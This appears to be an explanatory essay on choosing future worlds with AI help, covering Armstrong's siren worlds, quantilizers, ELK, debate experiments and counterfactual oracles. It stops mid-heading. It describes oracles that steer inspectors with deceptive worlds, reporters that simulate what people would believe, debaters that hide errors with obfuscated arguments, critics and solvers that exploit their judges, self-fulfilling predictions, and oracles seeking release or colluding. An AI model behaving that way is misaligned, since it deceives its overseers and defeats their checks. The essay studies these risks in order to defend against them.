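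Armstrong replied that achieving a very high score probably takes effort away from everything the score doesn't measure. If we want apples but count bananas, probably no one will grow apples in the top-scoring world.

The reader wasn't satisfied, and described a simple case that fits Armstrong's assumptions, in which apparent value and true value are unrelated among acceptable worlds. The world that looks best is then as good, on average, as any other acceptable world, so the operators lose nothing by choosing it.

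The reader seems right about how much Armstrong had shown at that point. If the scoring errors are independent and normally distributed, the top-scoring world is better than a typical acceptable one. It is worse if heavy-tailed errors dominate the top scores, if rare siren worlds are among the top scorers, or if achieving a high score uses up resources that some unmeasured good needed. So the argument needs an extra premise about the errors. Scarcity is probably the easiest to defend for whole futures, because any world has limited matter and energy, and any list of goods is likely to leave something out.

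Another reader thought all this was a convoluted way of saying that maximising the wrong thing gets you something you don't want, and was horrified by the idea of fixing a faulty goal by pursuing it less effectively. Armstrong pointed out that nobody has the right goal to use instead. His remedies are for people who know that their criteria are flawed, but not where, and will use them anyway.

### Goods that rise together

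In the discussion under *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, another commenter argued that marketing worlds are unlikely because the things people value are interconnected. If you tell a machine to optimise a car for speed, efficiency and durability, you won't get a brick-shaped car, even if you forget to mention aerodynamics, because a fast, efficient brick would be harder to build. Likewise, a society with the best possible freedom, education and equality would probably have little crime too.

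In the first example, the commenter thought a world chosen for its low abortion rate would probably also have less poverty, less sexism and fewer sexually transmitted diseases, because these things go together. Armstrong answered that the search would more likely return a world where nobody conceives, or one with no people. The commenter then proposed a more careful wording, which asked for a low percentage of conceptions ending in abortion in a liberal society where birth control and abortion are freely available. Armstrong said the example was only meant to show what happens when someone optimises for one thing without fully specifying what they want.

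His more general answer was that even if many worlds have a lot of two different goods, the world with the most of one may not have much of the other.

Goods that rise together in ordinary societies can compete at the extreme. Suppose, for example, that across ordinary societies each extra unit of education goes with 0.8 extra units of health, but that resources limit the square of education plus the square of health to 36. A society with 3 units of education can be expected to have 2.4 of health, which is within the limit. Someone who had studied only such societies would expect 6 units of education to bring 4.8 of health. But 6 squared is 36, so the society with the most education has no health.

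The car example works because aerodynamics is a means to speed. A car optimised only for speed, efficiency and durability would be streamlined, but it would probably have one hard seat and no heater. Many social goods are also means to other goals. Educated people tend to earn more, for instance, so a search for wealth would probably produce schools as well. But the comfort of people whom inspectors never meet doesn't make a world look better to those inspectors, so a search for the best-looking world would probably leave it out, as the car's design leaves out the heater.

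The commenter also thought Armstrong was treating AI as an all-powerful genie. The commenter argued that real people would have to live in the new society and help build it, and that human nature limits what they can become. This is a fair point about futures that people reach by ordinary routes, where schools, wealth and health are likely to keep helping each other. It is weaker when a search covers every possible design, including worlds whose inhabitants have a different nature.

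### Settling for less than the best

Armstrong's remedies all involve optimising less. The simplest is a form of satisficing, in which we decide what counts as an acceptable world and choose one at random from those that qualify. He thought a bar such as "yeah, that's really great" would probably yield a good world. Siren and marketing worlds are dangerous because they rank highest, but they are rare, and a random draw doesn't favour high scores.

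One reader noticed that the operators become more likely to get a horrific world as they raise their standards. The earlier model, with one siren in 100,000, behaves this way.

| Lowest apparent value accepted | Chance of drawing a siren | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 1 in 7,900 | +1.3 |
| 4 | about 1 in 235 | +1.8 |
| 6 | nearly 1 in 2 | −46 |

Raising the bar for an acceptable world removes ordinary worlds but none of the sirens, so sirens make up a growing share of what is left. The best bar is somewhere in the middle, but operators can't locate it without knowing how common sirens are. But with a modest bar, a randomly chosen acceptable world is equally safe whether the pool contains a thousand worlds or a trillion.

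The operators could also build the first acceptable world they find, as a commenter suggested. If the worlds come up in random order, this gives the same odds as drawing from the whole pool but requires far fewer inspections, only about 13 on average with a bar of 2. Any other order could change the odds. Starting with the simplest worlds might help, since a siren world needs extra machinery and should come up later, but the simplest world that looks acceptable might be peculiar.

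Armstrong's next suggestion was to take the best-looking world from a limited number. The search must be large enough to find a world worth having but small enough to avoid finding a siren. He thought a thousand random worlds would be far too few, and that the operators would probably need at least a trillion. In the discussion he gave an example with much larger numbers, where the operators might search 10^101 or 10^102 worlds if one in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world.

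A pool of 10^101 worlds should contain about ten acceptable ones. The chance that it contains none is about 0.005%, and the chance that it includes a siren or marketing world is about one in 10^19. A pool of 10^121 worlds would almost certainly include a siren or marketing world, which would then be chosen as the best-looking.

A reader objected that a smaller search doesn't change the proportion of siren worlds. Armstrong agreed but said the proportion doesn't matter here, because a siren wins whenever one is present. The operators therefore want a pool large enough to contain an acceptable world but small enough to contain no siren. His figures allow a range of twenty orders of magnitude for the pool's size, but he chose them to illustrate the idea. If sirens were more common than acceptable worlds, no pool size would work.

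His last suggestion was to search only realistic worlds. Suppose humanity faces 25 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a certain stock or support a certain charity. These lead to 2^25 futures, or about 33.5 million, and the operators could choose the best-looking one. A set this small is unlikely to contain a marketing world by chance. But it is much more likely to contain an acceptable world than 33.5 million random worlds are, because each future follows from decisions that people already think are important. A reader added that people tend to bring about futures they like, so a set of plausible futures already reflects human preferences to some extent.

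This works well if one future in 10^120 is a siren. If one in 100,000 is, the set would contain about 336 sirens, and the operators would have to cut the number of decisions to ten, which gives 1,024 futures, to lower the risk to about 1%. Armstrong also sets a condition that he calls crucial. If some of the decisions are about which AIs to switch on, none of those AIs may be optimising for the inspection criteria, because such an AI would be designing its future to meet them.

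### Quantilizers

The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a more precise way to limit optimization, called a quantilizer. It starts with a base distribution, a source of options that people consider reasonably safe, such as plans careful human planners would write. It ranks the options by apparent value and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, such as the top 1%.

*Embedded Agency* explains why a quantilizer should help with extremal Goodhart. Typical options avoid the problem, and optimising too hard leads away from them. A quantilizer stays close to typical options while still favouring those that look good.

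It also comes with a guarantee. An option in the top 1% becomes at most 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution, and every other option becomes impossible. So for any cost that is never negative:

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under the base distribution

Suppose one in a million of the planners' plans would cause a catastrophe that no reviewer could detect. A quantilizer with *q* = 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing one of these plans, even if they all look superb. This limit holds even if nobody knows what the catastrophe is or how the reviewers would miss it. In the model with one siren in 100,000, the same quantilizer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking a siren, and the expected true value of its choice is about +1.8.

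The guarantee weakens as *q* shrinks, because the allowed risk grows in proportion to 1/*q*. If the planners almost never produce an excellent plan, the operators need a tiny *q* to get one and must accept the higher risk. Heavy-tailed errors also limit the benefit, because the average true value of the top fraction eventually falls back as that fraction shrinks. Kwa and colleagues note that picking at random from everything above a threshold could describe a satisficing agent, so their theorem also applies to very demanding satisficers.

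Developers who use RLHF rely on a looser safeguard, which penalises the language model for moving away from the model they started with. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which averages how much more likely the new model has made each of its choices. Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while this distance stays as close to zero as you like.

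It does so by making a few absurdly high-scoring answers more common, though still rare. Suppose that answers with a reward of 10,000 or more have a probability of one in a trillion. If the model gives them one time in 1,000 and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02 because it is averaged over all the model's answers. Choosing the better of two ordinary answers would produce a KL divergence nearly ten times as large. A quantilizer with *q* = 1% couldn't make this change, because it can make each answer at most 100 times as likely, and these answers would have to become a billion times as likely.

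### Who supplies the worlds

All of these remedies depend on a harmless source of candidate worlds. A hostile oracle that supplies the candidates defeats every remedy by filling the pool with siren worlds, as Armstrong conceded for satisficing. A quantilizer's bound on risk still holds, but it only limits the risk to 100 times that of the base distribution, which the oracle has already made as large as it can be.

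The operators wanted an oracle because something has to propose worlds that people might want to live in, along with ways to reach them. Nobody knows how to draw a random future universe, and a truly random one would almost certainly be lifeless. But even an oracle that isn't hostile can bias the candidates. If its developers trained it to propose worlds that people approve of, every candidate will come from a search for approval, and choosing among them at random can't undo the effect of that search.

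The remedies also fail if bad worlds are common among the candidates to begin with. A commenter pointed out that many possible futures contain an "almost-friendly" AI, one whose makers nearly succeeded in giving it good goals. Such an AI might create a world that looks very good but lacks something essential. There are probably many more ways to get an AI's goals nearly right than exactly right, so these worlds could be at least as common as good ones.

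Suppose a third of the worlds that score above 2 in the model are near misses with a true value of −100. Choosing an acceptable world at random then gives an expected true value of about −32, and so does choosing the first acceptable one. A quantilizer's guarantee gives no useful protection when the base distribution is this bad.

A near miss that cared slightly too little about privacy might still build a world that most people would be glad to live in. But the theorems about omitted goods suggest that a small gap in an AI's goals can do great damage if the AI is powerful enough and nobody corrects it. To keep such worlds out of the pool, the operators would have to know beforehand which AIs were near misses, but they had hoped to learn that by looking at the worlds.

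## Whether an honest explainer could expose a bad world

Inspectors who can't find the harm in a proposed world might ask a second AI, one that is honest and on their side, to study the whole world and tell them what is wrong with it. The oracle is honest too, but it chooses which truths to show. Asking a second AI can only work if the harm can be explained in terms the inspectors understand, and in *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* Armstrong asks whether that is always possible.

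### Describing a hellworld and summarising it

At first it seems that some hellworlds must be beyond description. People can take in only a finite number of descriptions, and far fewer if their values have to stay the same while they listen. An AI trying to build a hellworld could make the hellish parts too complex for any of those descriptions to capture. Armstrong sees no reason to think that all indescribable worlds are good.

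He then adds a trustworthy AI, which always speaks to people in a way that increases their understanding. His argument about what it could do has four steps:

1. A hellworld is a world that goes against human values.
2. Human values are vague and changeable, so there must be some procedure for establishing what they are. It might pick out the values that stay constant, combine the ones that conflict, or work out what people would want on reflection. Without any such procedure, the word "hellworld" means nothing.
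3. The trustworthy AI can compare the world with the values that the procedure gives.
4. It can then tell people roughly which value the world violates, and which part of the procedure produced that value.

An honest AI can always summarise a hellworld, even if it can't describe what the victims experience. Suppose the victims are minds so unlike ours that we have no words for what they feel. The AI could still say that a trillion beings are in a state we would call torture if we understood it, and that our existing objection to hurting animals that cannot speak applies to them too.

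Human values come from humans, so it is hard to see how a world could violate them in a way that nobody could ever summarise for us. Armstrong thinks such a world is close to impossible by definition. Even if people never agreed on one way to formalise their values, the AI could still list the plausible versions under which the world is a hellworld and those under which it isn't.

### Unprovable truths and bad art

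Counterexamples are hard to give, because describing what is wrong with a world exposes it. When a commenter proposed a world where only animals, young children and dying patients feel unspeakable pain, Armstrong pointed out that the commenter had just described it. The commenter then tried two analogies.

The first analogy was with Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If an explanation is a kind of proof, some worlds might be bad even though no AI could explain why. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a statement about numbers can be true whether or not any procedure reaches it, whereas Armstrong ties the badness of a world to the result of a procedure. If that result is "bad", the steps that led to it are already a sort of explanation.

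The explanation might be far too long for a human to read, though. In 2016 three computer scientists proved that however you colour the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 with two colours, some three numbers of the same colour will satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². The result fits in one sentence, but the proof takes up about 200 terabytes, and no human can read it. People trust it because other programs can check it, but nobody has a program that could check an equally long explanation of why a world is bad.

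Another commenter pointed out that "summarise" could mean giving a trustworthy verdict or, as a proof does, picking out the information that shows people a result is true. In the first sense, the question becomes whether a trustworthy summariser exists. Armstrong's argument supports a summary of this kind, with an account of where the verdict came from, but it doesn't show that people could check the verdict.

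In the second analogy, the commenter knew that some works of art were bad but couldn't say why in formal language. Armstrong replied that this was what he feared. An honest AI could predict the inspectors' reaction instead of giving a reason, telling them that they would be appalled if they saw the whole world. But looking for long enough might change their values, so the AI would have to know which of their possible reactions to count. The procedure in step 2 decides this, and the argument assumes that the AI has the right procedure.

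### Heavens that nobody can explain

Steiner also finds indescribable hellworlds implausible, and in 2022 he claimed that there are no indescribable heavenworlds either. An indescribable heavenworld would be the best world ever, but it would look strange and bad at first, and would still look bad after people had examined it closely, thought it over and built tools to extend their judgement. Steiner was answering people who worry that humanity will block a glorious future by judging it with today's values. He thinks a good future is good for reasons that would make sense to him, if not at first, then after some thought or with help from tools whose logic he could follow. If it still seems bad after all that, he thinks somebody has probably made a mistake.

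A eutopia could still frighten people. Benjamin Franklin might have recoiled at seeing a surgeon open a patient's chest, but someone could have explained anaesthesia and infection to him in an afternoon.

One of Steiner's commenters suggested the claim might make more sense for heavens than for hells if arbitrarily clever deceivers exist. This seems right, since a deceiver has a motive to hide what is bad about a world but not what is good.

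Another commenter objected that nature has no obligation to make sense to us. Steiner replied that ethics differs from physics. Physicists study something that exists whatever anyone thinks, so they can be wrong about it, and it may be too complicated for a human mind. People change their ethical views because they live and grow, he said, so it makes no sense to suppose that the true ethics is too complicated for them. The commenter answered that the objection doesn't depend on physics. Chess, for example, is too complex for anyone to solve, and people's failure to understand something is more a fact about them than about the thing. A reader who believes in moral facts independent of human minds will not accept Steiner's reply either.

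The same commenter gave an example that doesn't depend on moral facts. A helper can count fruit but can't tell whether it has worms. It decides that you have too little fruit and fixes this by leaving you with two wormy apples. By its own standards it has done you a favour, and it would think you were foolish to complain. People judging a distant future could be in the same position, confident about what they can assess and unaware of flaws they can't detect.

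The example shows that judges can lack a concept they need. But somebody could explain worms to the helper, at least by saying that they make you wish you hadn't eaten the apple, so this isn't yet an example of a good that nobody can explain.

Another objection was that "makes sense to me" depends on who is speaking. Suppose a small genetic difference determines whether people, on reflection, think the characters they imagine have moral value. One group wants to alter human minds so that no one can imagine people, and the other finds the alteration repugnant. Each group's ideal world could be terrible to the other, although their brains are nearly the same. An honest explainer could tell both groups exactly what a world was like and why they disagreed about it, but it couldn't give them a single verdict on whether that world was good.

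Suppose an oracle tells its operators that a world is wonderful, that it will look bad to them however long they study it, and that no explanation is possible. If Steiner is right, they should reject the world. They should probably reject it even if he is wrong, because accepting this claim once would leave them no grounds for rejecting any other world recommended the same way. A hostile oracle could make the claim about any world, and an oracle with a mistaken idea of goodness might believe it.

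Armstrong's argument also applies in reverse. If the oracle has worked out that the world is good by human values, it should be able to say roughly which values the world serves and how it derived them. An oracle that can't do this may be using some other standard. If the operators refuse a world the oracle can't explain, they might lose a real heaven, but they can still ask for the best world it can explain.

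### Why the explainer is as hard to build as a friendly AI

Armstrong concluded that people could avoid hellworlds, and presumably aim for heavens, if they had a trustworthy AI that accepted correction and would debate with them or play devil's advocate. He was very sceptical that they could get one. He headed this part of the post "Trustworthy debate is FAI complete", where FAI stands for friendly AI. In computer science, a problem is complete for a class if a solution to it would also solve every other problem in the class. He thought that anyone who could build such an AI would probably have solved the problem of friendly AI.

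He doesn't explain why, but the definition of "trustworthy" is very demanding. To always increase people's understanding, the AI has to choose among a vast number of true statements, foresee how its listeners will take them, and tell real insight from the kind of seduction that a siren world offers. It also has to aim to help. The hostile oracle lacks only that aim. People who had a trustworthy AI could ask it to design the world and would not need the oracle.

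An explainer that only recognised extreme suffering might be easier to build, because it would not need a full theory of human values. It would also catch many of the worst worlds. But people would still need to know that it was honestly reporting what it had found.

### A reporter that tells people what they would believe

The obvious way to build an explainer is to train it on questions that people can already answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes why this might fail. In its example, developers train a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, then search for actions that lead to good-looking predictions. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that the footage shows happy people whatever is really happening. The prediction model needs information about the tampering to predict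 the footage correctly, and the problem is how to get that information out of it.

The standard example is a diamond in a vault. Developers add a second component, a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple cases in which people know the answer. Two very different reporters would do perfectly on those cases:

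- **The direct translator** finds whatever in the predictor's state represents the diamond and reports it.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person watching the footage would conclude, and reports that.

Training did not distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, but they give different answers if a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there, because a person watching would think so.

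Training may even favour the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose that people label 10,000 cases and a trick fools them in 20. The human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, but the direct translator is penalised for answering correctly in the 20 cases that people mislabelled. More careful labelling would help only if the labellers could spot the tricks.

*Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the difficulty as one of translating between two models of the world, the AI's and the human's. Both reflect the same reality, so a translation should exist, but nobody knows how to find it. If developers search for any mapping that fits the data, they may get the human simulator.

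The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. The human simulator seems to ignore everything in that state except the footage, so it should score poorly. But the Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that gets around this by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would think possible given the footage. It then answers as though that situation were real. Its answers now vary with the state but are no more truthful than before.

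These are worst-case arguments that training could produce a human simulator, and they don't show that it usually will. They matter for proposed worlds because a human simulator would be useless when inspectors most needed it. If inspectors asked whether a siren world was good, the simulator would predict that they would think so and answer yes, without any intent to deceive them.

### Setting one AI against another

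In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to get useful answers from AIs without having to trust them. Two AIs, each trying only to win, argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human judge picks the winner. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so that the best way to win would be to tell the truth.

Debate could help most with harm that is easy to recognise but hard to find. In the earlier example of a world whose victims are hidden in 10 of its million districts, inspectors needed about 370,000 random visits to be 99% sure of finding at least one of those districts. A debater arguing against the world could name one of them, and the inspectors would then need only one visit.

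UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists "obfuscated arguments" as an established problem for debate. A dishonest AI can sometimes argue in a way that stops an honest one from efficiently pointing out its mistakes. Suppose the dishonest AI defends a world with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of them false, and neither AI knows which. The honest AI can say that the argument must be wrong somewhere, but can't say where. A judge who checks 20 steps at random will find nothing wrong 98% of the time. Because of this problem, the institute does not expect debate in its present form to settle into approximate honesty, according to its alignment team's research agenda. Irving has written that later experiments were too underpowered to detect the problem, so their good results are only weak evidence against it.

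The debaters also have to argue faithfully against each other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) acknowledges that its simple form of debate assumes they will. Two copies of a hostile oracle might prefer to only pretend to disagree.

### Experiments with human judges

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after three rounds with either two debaters or one adviser, with 448 sessions of each kind. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people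 on little-known developments in science and technology.

| Experiment | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Judges did better with debate in both experiments. In the second, the group started below chance, so answering by coin toss would have raised its accuracy to about 50% and achieved half of the 16-point gain. In the first, debate's advantage over a single adviser was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views but only 4.7 points among sceptics, too small to be statistically significant.

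Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to related questions that the debaters hadn't discussed. Accuracy was 58.4%, not significantly above chance. Discussing a debate in groups afterwards didn't improve accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after). Combining separate votes, weighted by each person's confidence, raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. Operators with several inspectors should therefore probably have them vote before they talk.

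The single adviser in these experiments is a weak competitor because the researchers made it argue for a wrong answer about half the time, but it is still informative about oracles. In 140 of Rahman's sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. The judge ended up wrong in about half of these sessions.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested a more realistic adviser, which gave its own answer. The study asked 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that the model was right most of the time. Half of them read AI-written arguments for both answers before questioning it, but the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Across both groups, people were right 71% of the time after talking to the model. They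 would have done better by accepting its direct answers, which were 75% accurate.

For a proposed world, though, accuracy on the cases the oracle gets wrong matters more than total accuracy, because those are the cases an explainer is meant to help with. An inspector who always deferred to the oracle would score well if most of its proposals were good, but would also approve every bad one. People who had read both arguments did better on the questions that the model got wrong. This result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating.

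An explanation can also make people trust an AI too much. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), fact-checkers who saw an AI assistant's verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided checkers on the claims the assistant had got wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a clearer display of an AI agent's actions and assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Inspectors might do better with an explainer that pointed them to evidence without giving a verdict.

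All these questions had known answers, because researchers need them to score the judges. Nobody has a known answer to whether a society is good, so it's unclear how much of the benefit would carry over to that question.

### When the judge can be swayed

Debate favours the truth only if judges respond to the truth more than to style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AIs debate who was guilty in detective stories, and rewrote one side's speeches to exploit common biases, such as a preference for longer arguments. The rewritten speeches sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Among 369 judges, the rewriting moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. Only 30% of the judges could identify that side, and they chose it less often than the others did (48% against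 63%).

The judges were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This difference is harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues used only four stories and never changed the speaking order within a story. The truth may have been easier to see in two of them.

The effect of style isn't overwhelming, but these debaters were following instructions rather than trying everything that might work. A search for debaters who win would find the styles that best persuade the judge, much as a search for attractive worlds finds whatever persuades inspectors.

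Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed something similar with an AI judge. They trained one model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, while a weaker model judged whether each solution was right. Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer and raised the solver's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%.

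In early runs, however, the critic wrote longer and longer objections until it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers had to limit its word count, and they think debate training probably produces critics that exploit the judge by default. A critic like that would get good worlds rejected along with bad ones. But a limit of 150 words, the longest they found effective, might leave an honest critic too little room to explain what was wrong with a bad world.

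Carro and colleagues got mixed results from AI judges. Debate raised one model's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while another's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not statistically significant. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a possible reason for such differences. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, and adding a critic helped the judge in three. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to treat the critic's objections as testimony and summarise them instead of checking them. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to a single critique.

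Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the second condition would be a serious obstacle for operators. They could check a critic's claim that a certain district contains a prison, but they could check a claim that the inhabitants' contentment was worthless only against their own judgement, which the oracle had set out to win over.

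## Oracle designs that remove the motive to steer

An oracle has a reason to influence people only if it gains from what they do with its answers. Some researchers have tried to change what earns an oracle its reward, so that it gains nothing by influencing its readers. Their designs assume an oracle that cares only about the reward its builders give it. Armstrong's hostile oracle wants terrible outcomes for their own sake, and a new reward scheme wouldn't change that. The designs are therefore for people who are still deciding what kind of oracle to build.

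### Predictions that make themselves true

Even an oracle whose only goal is accuracy can gain by influencing people. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of asking a question-answering system what a share will cost a week from now. Anyone who knows the answer will take it into account when trading, so the answer affects the price. This could spoil a forecast that would have been right if nobody had heard it. It could also make a forecast self-fulfilling, as when a predicted bank failure leads depositors to withdraw their money.

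Suppose that without a forecast, the share will end the week at either 90 or 110, with equal probability, and the oracle loses points equal to the square of its error. If it predicts 100 and nobody reacts, it is off by 10 either way and loses 100 points. But if it predicts that the share will be worthless and everyone sells, the price falls to zero and the oracle loses nothing. An oracle that minimizes its lost points will predict the crash, although harming the company isn't one of its goals. Requiring honesty wouldn't help, because the prediction comes true.

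### The counterfactual oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from confinement. If release brings more reward than anything else, the oracle will give that answer. Its builders could remove this motive by switching it off before anyone read its answer, but then it would also have no reason to give a useful one.

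Their counterfactual oracle gets around this with a random event called an erasure. Most of the time there is no erasure. The oracle switches off with a reward of zero, and people then read its answer. Occasionally there is one, and nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits to see what happens in the world and scores the answer against it. The reward is:

R = I_E × S(F, *o*)

F is the quantity people asked about, *o* is the oracle's answer, and I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning the oracle gets its highest expected score by reporting its real expectation of F. One such rule is −(F − *o*)², the negative of the squared error, as in the share example.

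Suppose operators ask this oracle to forecast the share price, and an erasure happens 1% of the time. In an erasure nobody reads the forecast, so nobody sells because of it, and the price still ends at 90 or 110. The oracle then loses 100 points if it forecast 100, and an average of 10,100 points if it forecast zero. In the other 99% of cases, a forecast of zero might well cause a crash, but the oracle earns nothing for being right. Its expected reward is therefore −1 for forecasting 100 and −101 for forecasting zero, so it forecasts 100.

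In general, the oracle does best by reporting the expected value of F given that nobody reads its answer, and no answer can change that value. Everitt and colleagues describe the same result in terms of incentives. The oracle never has a reason to influence the world and a way to do so at the same time.

The argument fails if the oracle can tamper with the scoring system or affect when erasures happen. It can also fail if operators respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle might foresee this and predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer, which could be self-fulfilling.

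The main drawback is that the forecast describes a world in which nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. If the forecast was public, a company made 70% of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of what the network had predicted. For a company that would have made 6, the network learned to predict 6, and the company then made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for forecasts that nobody saw but not for public ones. A public forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but training did not reward the network for giving it.

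The oracle in Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) plans as if people always saw a blank screen, whereas the 2017 design actually hides some answers. Holtman's oracle works out which answer would best predict events in that imagined world, then displays it on the real screen. Nobody has to throw any answers away, but the oracle now has to predict how people behave when they see a blank screen, which it has never observed. The earlier design provides this experience by actually erasing answers. Holtman suggests that the oracle could learn instead from occasions when people were reading answers to unrelated questions, since those answers told them nothing about the present question.

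Both versions work well for warnings. People who ask which risks lie ahead want to hear what will happen if nobody is warned, so that they can prevent it.

### Scoring the forecast of a society

A counterfactual oracle's plan for a good society can't be scored, because in an erasure nobody reads the plan and so nobody builds the society. Armstrong and O'Rourke see the same difficulty with medicine. The oracle can usefully predict whether a treatment will work only if somebody tests the treatment whenever an erasure happens. Operators could similarly write the plan themselves, commit to carrying it out in an erasure, and ask the oracle to forecast the results. But they would then have to be willing to build the society just to score the forecast.

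The operators would also need an outcome that an automatic system can measure. Such a system can look up a share price or a rainfall total, but not whether a society is good. It could record life expectancy, or the proportion of residents who say they are happy 30 years later. The oracle would have an incentive to forecast these figures accurately, but they are only inspection criteria, and a society could meet them without being good. If the operators tried one plan after another until the forecast looked superb, they would be searching for a marketing world themselves, even though the oracle's forecasts were honest.

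Asking the oracle to forecast people's own work might be better. Suppose that in an erasure a committee spends five years designing a new town, and the system scores the oracle on how well it predicted the committee's decisions. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow a single erasure to cover many questions, with the scores added together, so the oracle could predict the design one decision at a time. When there is no erasure, the operators read the forecast and get a draft of the design five years early. The oracle gains nothing by making this draft more appealing than the design the committee would have produced. But the draft will be no better than the committee's design, and people wanted an oracle to get something better than they could think of themselves.

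### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design only lets the oracle pick one answer from a list that people have written and consider safe. If the list has *n* answers, the oracle's choice can carry at most log₂ *n* bits of information. A choice among 32 answers carries at most five bits, about as much as one letter of the alphabet. A superintelligence might be able to talk people into anything with a long essay, but it is hard to see how it could do that with only a letter's worth of information.

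Restricting the oracle to a list of answers gives some protection even if it is hostile, because the worst it can do is pick the most harmful one. But this protection depends on how harmful the listed answers are, and nobody knows how short a dangerous message could be.

People always read this oracle's answers, so it can still make its predictions come true. Suppose the list names 32 companies, and the oracle's reward ranges from 1 if its choice is the week's best performer to 0 if it is the worst. If investors buy whichever company it names, the oracle chooses the winner by naming it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it. For example, predicting which of 32 molecules will kill a malaria parasite in a dish doesn't change which one does.

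The oracle must also maximize only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Several oracles could do the same. Suppose the operators trust messages of up to five bits but need a ten-bit answer to choose among 1,024 possibilities. They could get five bits from each of two oracles, provided they can check the first half and settle its reward before they ask for the second. If they can't check the first half until they have both, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, and both would gain when people put the halves together.

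A design for a world is far too long for this. Even the crude description used earlier, one yes or no for each of a million districts, would take 200,000 five-bit answers. The operators would have to check each answer before asking for the next, and they often couldn't, because whether one part of a society works depends on the other parts. For example, a rule letting every town set its own taxes might be harmless or ruinous, depending on who pays for the hospitals.

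The answer to "Is this world good?" would fit easily because it needs only one bit. But the operators would have to decide whether the answer was right before they could reward it, and they asked the oracle because they couldn't judge the world themselves.

They could also write 32 designs themselves and let the oracle choose one. If one design in 100,000 is terrible in a way they can't detect, the chance that their list contains one is about 0.03%, so even a hostile oracle would rarely have a terrible design to pick. This is safe for much the same reason as searching a limited number of worlds, except that here people do all the designing.

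They would still need a way to reward a good choice. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss a similar case, in which a funder asks which of several research projects is most likely to succeed. The funder could fund both the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The comparison can be entirely subjective. People could compare two experimental towns this way after ten years, but they can't run two futures for humanity side by side. A subjective comparison would also reward the oracle for winning approval again, although with 32 options it can only choose the one people will overrate the most.

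### A predictor with no aims

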